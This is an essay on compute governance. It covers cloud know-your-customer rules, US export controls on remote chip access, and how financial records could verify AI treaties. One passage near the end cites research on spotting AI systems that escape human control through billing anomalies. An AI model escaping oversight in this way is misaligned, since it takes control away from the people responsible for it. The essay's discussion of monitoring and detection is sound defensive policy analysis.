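In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 BIS barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether the ban covered chips that a data centre would keep and rent to a Chinese company.

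In one such deal, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a contract worth about $100 million, according to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. By the Commerce Department's performance measure, the chips equal about 5,200 H100s, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 55 days at the speed assumed earlier. Alibaba and ByteDance also reportedly trained models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia.

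### The orders of 2021 and 2023 and the proposal of 2024

Customer checks began as a measure against hackers. On 19 January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Mondaq's *Cloud Services Compliance* (2024) explains that foreign attackers were renting American servers, and that investigators struggled to get information before the evidence disappeared.

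In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) applied customer checks to AI. They proposed that the US government set a compute threshold and adjust it over time, so that the checks would cover developers of high-risk frontier models and largely spare others. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim considered this more precise and flexible than existing controls on frontier AI, because a provider can refuse or stop serving one customer without cutting off a whole country.

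President Biden's AI order, also from October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote its own definition, this meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a very large cluster.

The US Department of Commerce (2024) combined the two orders in a proposed rule on 29 January 2024. American providers would have had to run a "customer identification program", make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report the training of large models. The proposal reached far beyond AI developers because, according to Mondaq, it covered free trials and services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers.

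Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the department appears never to have issued a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed the rule in March 2025 as proposed but not enacted. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the duty to report AI training. His own 2021 order still supports the identity checks, so the department could revive them.

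### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act is an attempt by Congress to settle whether export controls can cover rented chips. It would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted technology as it does shipments. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the department would first have to find that the use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

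The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, but the Senate has not passed it. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

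Similar provisions may become law by another route. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which includes measures to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

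### Customer checks in the chip export rules

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many chips most countries could import, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. A draft replacement would have required American approval for AI chip exports worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that operators of medium-sized installations would have had to disclose their business and how they used the chips, and accept inspections. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026.

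The rule now in force is narrower. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. It took effect four days later. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know that it gives, or will give, a restricted company access to more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

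The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Unlike the measure in Part 850, this one adjusts for precision. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a total of about 15,800, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed the limit.

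At the speed assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take about four months to perform as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's training and just over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations. The limit is therefore low enough to hinder a leading developer, but a patient one could still train a strong model below it, because the limit restricts capacity and not how long the chips are rented.

The bureau also claims that the rule of October 2023 already covered some rentals, including those in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's statements about past deals contestable. The older 50 per cent test and the new limit can give different results. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies and pass the older test, but it would exceed the new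 limit about 65 times over. One with 700 H100s could rent them all to a Chinese company and stay within the new limit, but it would fail the older test. Under its own 50 per cent test, Nvidia will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

The new rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress, and then issued the rule without them.

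### How a check works

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a Malaysian data centre for 1,024 H100s for 30 days. The data centre first establishes who the customer is and who owns it. The 2024 proposal would have required the names of individuals who control the customer or own at least 25 per cent of it. Five owners with 20 per cent each could have gone unnamed unless one had substantial control. The 2026 rule depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so it would cover the Singapore company if its ultimate parent were headquartered in Shanghai.

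Next, the data centre operator asks what the chips are for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to a customer with no Chinese owner if that customer will train a model for a Chinese company or supply models to one. The operator therefore needs to know about its customer's customers. The rule does not, however, require a licence for computing power used only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to the bureau.

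The order's 1,024 chips score about 16.2 million in total, so the order exceeds the limit by itself. A smaller order could exceed it when combined with others, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether a data centre must add up the capacity it rents to separate Chinese customers.

The data centre's operator must then watch for changes in who owns the customer and whom it works for, a duty that Part 850 does not place on investors. If a Shanghai group buys the Singapore company or has it train a model, the operator may need a licence even though the chips have not moved.

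As a last step, the 2024 proposal would have required the provider to report the training of a large model to the Commerce Department. The 2026 rule requires a licence application for a restricted rental, but has no general duty to report customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chip suppliers must obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead.

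### What a provider sees and what a bank sees

A bank that handles the Singapore company's rent sees a payment to a data centre. The data centre knows what it supplied in return.

| Information | Cloud provider | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Payer, payee and amount | Yes, for its own bills | Yes |
| Customer's owners | If it checks them | Usually, for its own customers |
| Type and number of chips | Yes | Only if it obtains the invoice or contract |
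| Chip-hours | Yes | Only if it obtains the invoice |
| Speed of the network between chips | Yes | No |
| Links between accounts | Shared owners, payment cards and log-in addresses | Shared owners, signatories and transfers |
| Payments to other cloud companies | No | Yes, if they pass through the same bank |
| Power use and network traffic over time | Usually | No |
| Code, data and finished model | Not normally | No |

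A cloud provider's records are much better evidence of compute use than a bank's, but a bank can see more of a customer's activity. If a customer splits its rentals evenly among five providers, each provider sees only a fifth of them, while a single bank may handle all five payments.

#### One invoice

The Malaysian data centre's invoice lists 1,024 H100s for 720 hours, or 737,280 chip-hours. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74, the bill is about $2.02 million. Multiplying the chip-hours by the H100's hourly peak with 8-bit numbers gives an upper bound:

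737,280 × 7.1 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The customer cannot have trained a model with 10²⁵ operations on these chips in that month. At the speed assumed earlier, the likely total is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

This calculation depends on the type of chip. By the Commerce Department's measure, Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful as the H100. If the invoice listed only "737,280 GPU-hours" and the chips were B200s, the upper bound with 8-bit numbers would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the invoice would no longer rule out a run of 10²⁵.

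The bank sees only the $2.02 million. It could divide this by a market price per chip-hour, which gives about 737,000 chip-hours at $2.74 or about 572,000 at the median advertised price of $3.53. But the customer may have negotiated a discount, paid part of the bill in advance or bought data storage. Without the invoice, the bank can make a rough estimate of the chip-hours but cannot set a reliable upper bound.

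Neither the chip-hours nor the bill shows whether the customer trained a model. With 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, the customer could train a model with 37 billion active parameters on about 4.8 trillion tokens. It could also run a finished model of that size and process about 14 trillion tokens for users, or somewhat fewer, since chips often work less efficiently when they generate text. Both records would be the same in either case, or if the chips had sat idle.

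Providers may be able to use other data to distinguish these uses. In a large training run, the chips usually work steadily for weeks and exchange updates at regular intervals, while a chatbot's computing load varies with user demand. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, argues that providers can identify the type of work and the compute it consumed, mostly from information they already have. This is promising for ordinary training, but reinforcement learning mixes training with text generation, and a customer could alter the pattern to conceal its work.

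### Objections and replies

Checks cost money, and most cloud customers are not training anything dangerous. Egan and Heim would therefore limit extra checks to customers above a compute threshold. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $190 million at the October price, so very few customers would qualify. This is a good answer to complaints about their own scheme, but it does little to answer complaints about the 2024 proposal, which required identity checks for accounts of any size. The 2026 limit is far lower than 10²⁶ operations would imply, and a data centre has to investigate ownership before it knows which customers count towards the limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some data centres will have to renegotiate contracts to get the information they need.

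Customers also have reason to worry about privacy, because a model's code and training data may be its developer's most valuable secrets. Heim, Fist and colleagues reply that a provider can count chips and hours without reading the code or data. That protects the content of the work but not the customer's identity, owners or plans. The 2026 rule adds another difficulty by requiring a data centre to share information about its customer screening with a chip supplier that also sells to its competitors.

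A customer could split its order to stay below a limit. If it opens several accounts with one provider, shared owners or payment cards may reveal the split. Using several providers is harder to detect because each sees only its own part, which makes proposals for reporting to a central authority attractive. Splitting a large training run across distant buildings slows it down, because the chips exchange data more slowly. The 2026 rule counts data centres together if they share work over a network. But a customer that wants to generate text or run many small experiments can use unconnected data centres with little loss of efficiency.

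Providers outside the United States may ignore American rules. Egan and Heim recommend persuading other governments to adopt similar schemes. The 2026 rule relies instead on control of the chips. It applies to data centres abroad that hold the restricted hardware, even if the operator had no part in importing it. An operator that refuses to cooperate may lose access to new chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The threat of losing access to chips is effective as long as data centres want Nvidia's, but it has little effect on a provider that uses Chinese ones.

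Nvidia also plans to require some cloud companies abroad to install software that tracks where its chips are, according to Eastland. Such software could reveal smuggling, but a customer in Shanghai could still use a chip that stays in Malaysia.

The largest remaining gap is inside the United States. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that chips in an American data centre have never been exported, so the text of the 2026 rule does not cover them. A Chinese company could rent 1,024 H100s in Virginia without triggering the licence requirement that applies in Malaysia. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have made the American provider identify that customer.

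## Financial records as evidence of compliance with AI agreements

No governments have yet agreed to limit the scale of AI training, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

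A state or company that wanted to break an AI treaty would need unmonitored chips and would usually have to pay for them, so financial records could help reveal a violation.

### The role of money in verification proposals

Financial intelligence is the study of payments and accounts to uncover hidden activity. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and that governments monitor payments to known chip makers and compare them with customs records. They class financial intelligence as one of the "national technical means", which a country can use without the permission of the country it suspects.

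A government with satellites can photograph any country, but it mainly sees the payments that pass through its own banks. Dollar payments between foreign companies usually settle through banks in the United States, so American officials can often trace what a Chinese company buys abroad. Chinese officials have no comparable view of an American developer's payments to an American supplier.

Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent a suspicious activity report from the early 2010s that led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. Bribery is easier to detect through financial records because the payment is itself the crime, whereas many purchases of AI hardware are legitimate. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They add that violators can use shell companies, that bank secrecy laws and poor international cooperation limit what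 officials can see, and that the method may be too invasive.

Scher and Thiergart discuss financial records in only a few lines. They write that a covert AI project might leave "a substantial money trail" when it buys chips, raw materials and data-centre components, and they rate the method as highly feasible within a year. That is a plausible estimate of how soon governments could start, since they already collect payment data, but it doesn't cover how many violations they would find.

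Financial records have a much smaller role in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). It proposes six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Financial audits are among 15 supplementary methods that Baker and colleagues consider too narrow or too easy to circumvent. An auditor would check whether an organisation's cash flows add up. A related "sanity check" would test whether the spending makes sense. For example, a major AI company would attract suspicion if it claimed to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations.

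This low ranking seems right if the violator is a state, which can forge its own accounts. But forgery requires accountants and suppliers who know about it, and any of them might report it to a whistleblower programme. Baker and colleagues make the same point about weak methods in general.

The draft treaty has no separate provision for financial intelligence. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could use "sales records and other financial information from chip distributors" to find chips within their borders. They also rate eleven methods of locating chips by the size of cluster each could find, but financial intelligence is not one of them. The closest is supply chain tracking, which relies on manufacturers' sales records. They rate it as very useful to foreign verifiers even for clusters of 16 H100s, but only somewhat useful to domestic authorities at that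 size. This is odd, because domestic authorities would have the complete records, while foreign verifiers might see only samples.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only two, by Wasil and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, include financial intelligence. The paper groups financial intelligence with methods for tracking new chips rather than methods for finding hidden ones. This makes sense because a payment can reveal that someone has acquired chips, but usually not where the chips are now.

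Other work from 2026 mentions money only briefly. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that private companies in market economies could not easily hide hardware purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The argument is weaker for states, the violators a treaty's members would worry about most.

A treaty might also ban research into better algorithms, but financial records would be even less useful for detecting violations of that ban. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests using financial intelligence to detect when known AI organisations rent chips or hire staff. But Scher also cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour per chip, eight H100s cost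 about $16,000 a month. A bank would have no reason to notice a payment of that size, so the researchers' salaries would probably be a better clue.

### Estimating compute from company accounts

An analyst who wants to turn money into chips can start with what the sellers earned or with what the buyers spent.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) estimates world chip output from sales figures. It takes sales of 3.5 million Blackwell chips, the generation that Nvidia introduced after the H100, and assumes that these represent 75 per cent of Nvidia's capacity and that Nvidia represents 80 per cent of the world's. The 3.5 million chips are then 60 per cent of world output, which implies a total of about 5.8 million, although the paper rounds this to 5 million. The total is sensitive to the assumed shares. It would be 4.6 million if both were ten percentage points higher, and 7.7 million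 if both were ten points lower.

The same paper treats Nvidia's revenue as an approximate measure of growth in chip sales. Revenue also rises when Nvidia raises its prices or sells more networking equipment, so it can grow faster than the number of chips sold.

The next step is to find out who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to specific companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They use this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

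These figures have no stated error ranges, and a 5 per cent error in the world total of about 20 million chips would amount to about a million chips. A global count can rule out ten million hidden chips, but not a hidden cluster of 20,000, which is 0.1 per cent of the total.

Buyers' accounts are more specific. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026). That would rent about 305,000 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each, 418,000 at $2, or 237,000 at $3.53. The true number of chips may be outside this range, because Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, large customers negotiate discounts, and "infrastructure" can include more than chip time.

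At the middle price and the usual 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Anthropic's spending would pay for about 3.9 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly eight times the training compute of Grok 4. The accounts do not show how much of this Anthropic used for training. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes data on compute use as highly sensitive because competitors could use it to compare companies' resources and research productivity. It also notes that many leading developers stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. A treaty would therefore have to require these developers to resume reporting it.

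Revenue is a worse guide to a company's compute use than spending. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was only about $4.6 billion, so an analyst who assumed that the company could not spend more on compute than it earned would have missed over a third of its compute spending. Investors can pay the difference, and so could a state.

### What $1 billion of chips can do

If inspectors know that a company spent $1 billion on an AI data centre but not what it bought, they can divide the spending by the installed cost per chip to estimate the number of chips, then convert that number into operations.

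If an installed H100 costs $45,000, the company has about 22,000 of them. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they can perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

A chip's installed cost includes its share of the servers, networking and other equipment. Rahman multiplies the chip's price by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the rest of the cluster, which roughly doubles it. By this method, the chips mentioned earlier that Hao Global bought for about $23,000 each would cost $46,000 installed. Earthmade's price of $282,000 for an eight-chip server implies $43,000 per installed chip. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which implies $63,000 per installed chip if their figure excludes the servers.

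The range of $43,000 to $63,000 is therefore reasonable for H100s, but a company building a data centre now might buy newer chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Roughly doubling the middle of that range gives an installed cost of about $71,000. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is about 2.3 times as powerful as an H100.

| Assumptions for $1 billion | Chips | Operations in 90 days |
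|---|---|---|
| H100s at $45,000, 40 per cent utilisation, all running from day 1 | 22,200 | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Cost of $43,000 | 23,300 | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Cost of $63,000 | 15,900 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation of 20 per cent | 22,200 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation of 60 per cent | 22,200 | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips arrive evenly over the 90 days | 22,200 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| All chips arrive on day 60 | 22,200 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| B200s at $71,000 | 14,200 | 1 × 10²⁶ |
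| H100s at $63,000, 20 per cent utilisation, arriving on day 60 | 15,900 | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| H100s at $43,000, 60 per cent utilisation, all running from day 1 | 23,300 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about 13. Utilisation and the delivery date matter more than price, but payment records are least informative about them. Buyers often pay deposits months before chips arrive, and the chips may then sit unused until a building or power connection is ready.

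Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the treaty's threshold. Even the lowest estimate is eight times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors could be confident that the company was able to exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would ban training above 10²⁷ operations. The H100s could not reach that level in 90 days even at their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which would give about 3.6 × 10²⁶. If the ban were set at 10²⁵, the company's ability to exceed it would depend on when the chips arrived and how well they ran.

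A disadvantage of a low threshold is that violations cost much less. Performing 10²⁴ operations in 90 days takes about 320 H100s, which cost roughly $14 million installed. Payments of that size are common in many industries.

Inspectors would also need to know whether the company bought or rented the chips. At $2.74 an hour, $1 billion rents enough H100-hours for about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the highest estimates in the table. Renting looks much cheaper because a buyer keeps the chips after the 90 days and can use them for years.

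### What the total cannot settle

Neither a cloud provider's bill nor a perfect estimate of the operations performed can show whether they were used for training or for serving users. A total of 7 × 10²⁵ operations could also be either one forbidden run or 70 runs of 10²⁴ operations each. Financial investigators face a similar difficulty, since transaction data alone can't definitively identify a financial crime (*Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence*, 2024). A training run is further removed from the payment than most financial crimes are.

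Dividing one run among several cloud providers adds to the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this "compute structuring", by analogy with criminals who split up payments to avoid bank reports. Even an investigator who adds up all the bills cannot tell whether they are for parts of the same run.

Chips that a country both makes and uses are even harder to track. If a Chinese developer buys Huawei chips made in China and pays in yuan through a Chinese bank, foreign banks and customs officers have no record of the sale. If a state factory supplies a state laboratory, there may be no market price, so an analyst who divided the recorded payment by $45,000 per chip could greatly underestimate the number of chips.

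Records of current spending also omit chips bought before the treaty. The draft treaty's designers would therefore examine manufacturers' sales records from the previous few years, but these records are misleading if the official buyer passed the chips to someone else. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is more than four times the number of H100s that $1 billion buys.

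Governments can hide both chips and spending. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, and most members of the US Congress did not know what they were funding. The United States now publishes the total of its main intelligence budget but few details. It requested $52.6 billion for fiscal 2013, so a $1 billion data centre would have been less than 2 per cent of that budget.

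Monitoring for unusual payments works best when the spending is unauthorised. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting AI systems that escape human control, suggests looking at billing anomalies and patterns of compute purchases. It describes this as less useful when an institution has approved the spending, because the payments then look like ordinary expenses. The same problem would arise with a state that secretly broke a treaty, since its own officials would have approved every invoice.

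### The nuclear precedent

Governments have spent decades trying to detect secret nuclear programmes, which, like AI projects, need specialised equipment from foreign suppliers. Financial records have helped, but mostly after investigators knew where to look.

In the late 1980s the Atlanta branch of an Italian bank, Banca Nazionale del Lavoro, lent Iraq more than $4 billion without proper authorisation. Some of the money supported purchases for Iraq's weapons programmes. The lending was exposed only when two employees came forward, and the FBI raided the branch in August 1989. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites in those years, but they discovered its secret uranium enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

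The case of Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman accused of supplying Iran's missile programme, shows that financial records are more useful for documenting evasion than for detecting it. The US Treasury placed his company under sanctions in 2006. In 2009 prosecutors in New York charged him with using false company names to get payments through American banks. Bank records helped to document how he evaded the sanctions, but officials had identified the company years earlier. Screening for the company's name did not catch the aliases.

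The IAEA's best-known discoveries relied mainly on evidence other than financial records. Scher and colleagues mention the satellite images and documents that governments provided about Iran's undeclared enrichment, and the intelligence that led the agency to demand a special inspection in North Korea. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites Operation Outside the Box, in which Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and predicts that intelligence agencies will similarly search for secret data centres and their front companies.

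Information from sellers has often been more useful than information from banks. After investigators exposed the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, the IAEA set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade and asked companies to share suspicious enquiries. An enquiry describes what the buyer wants, often in technical detail, while a bank may see only a price. This experience supports the draft AI treaty's emphasis on sales records.

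The 2015 nuclear deal required Iran to get approval through a special procurement channel before importing certain goods with nuclear uses. Buying these goods outside the channel broke the rules, so investigators did not have to prove what Iran meant to do with them. The draft AI treaty similarly requires 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer of AI chips. If investigators found a payment for chips but no approved transfer, they would have good evidence of a violation without knowing anything about training. Financial records are therefore much more useful for enforcing a rule on acquiring chips than a rule on using them.

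AI is likely to be a harder case for two reasons. First, Scher points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. Second, many thousands of companies have a good reason to buy GPUs, whereas so few have a good reason to buy uranium enrichment equipment that a single order can justify an investigation.

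### Checking money against other evidence

Financial records become more useful once investigators can compare them with evidence about the chips themselves.

| Evidence | What it adds to a payment record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customs data | Type, quantity and route of imported goods | Misses chips made at home; repeats false declarations |
| Power use | Roughly how much equipment is running, and when | Other industries also use large, steady amounts of power |
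| Satellite images | Location and approximate size of a large data centre | Unreliable for small sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | The purpose of a purchase | Accounts may be incomplete or false |
| Inspections | A count of the chips and their serial numbers | Inspectors need access |

Suppose a country declares a data centre with 15,000 H100s, but the operator's accounts show $1 billion spent on the hardware. At $43,000 to $63,000 per chip, the operator should have got between 16,000 and 23,000 chips. The declared figure is only slightly below that range, so the accounts alone are weak evidence that the country left chips out of its declaration.

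Suppose an operator declares 15,000 H100s, but the manufacturer's sales records show that it bought 22,000. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so 22,000 should draw about 29 megawatts. The electricity meter shows only 20 megawatts, which matches the declared 15,000. About 7,000 chips are therefore switched off, awaiting delivery or somewhere else.

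If the chips are running somewhere else, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days while drawing about 9 megawatts, and satellites might miss them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish a precise limit, but smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings. Financial records may be a better starting point than satellite images for finding small clusters. A hundred H100s can fit in a 12-metre container, but they would cost about $4.5 million to install and would probably appear in a seller's records.

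Financial records can also help explain satellite or power-meter data. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, there are an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines can draw power in a similar pattern. A smelter pays for ore, and a cryptocurrency mine usually buys specialised mining machines. If a supposed smelter pays a server manufacturer instead, inspectors have a good reason to visit.

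Investigators should not count the same evidence twice. A bank's copy of an invoice and a customs declaration may agree only because the same exporter wrote both, as some of the smuggling cases show. An electricity meter or a physical count is a more independent check.

Other governments also have to find the evidence convincing. Under the draft treaty, a short-notice inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory, although a refusal would look suspicious. A government that asks for an inspection may not be able to reveal a bank's confidential report or the secret source behind a payment record. National financial intelligence units can exchange information through the Egmont Group, but China has long stayed outside it. A manufacturer's sales record that lists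 serial numbers would be easier to show to the council, and inspectors could check it directly against the chips in the building.
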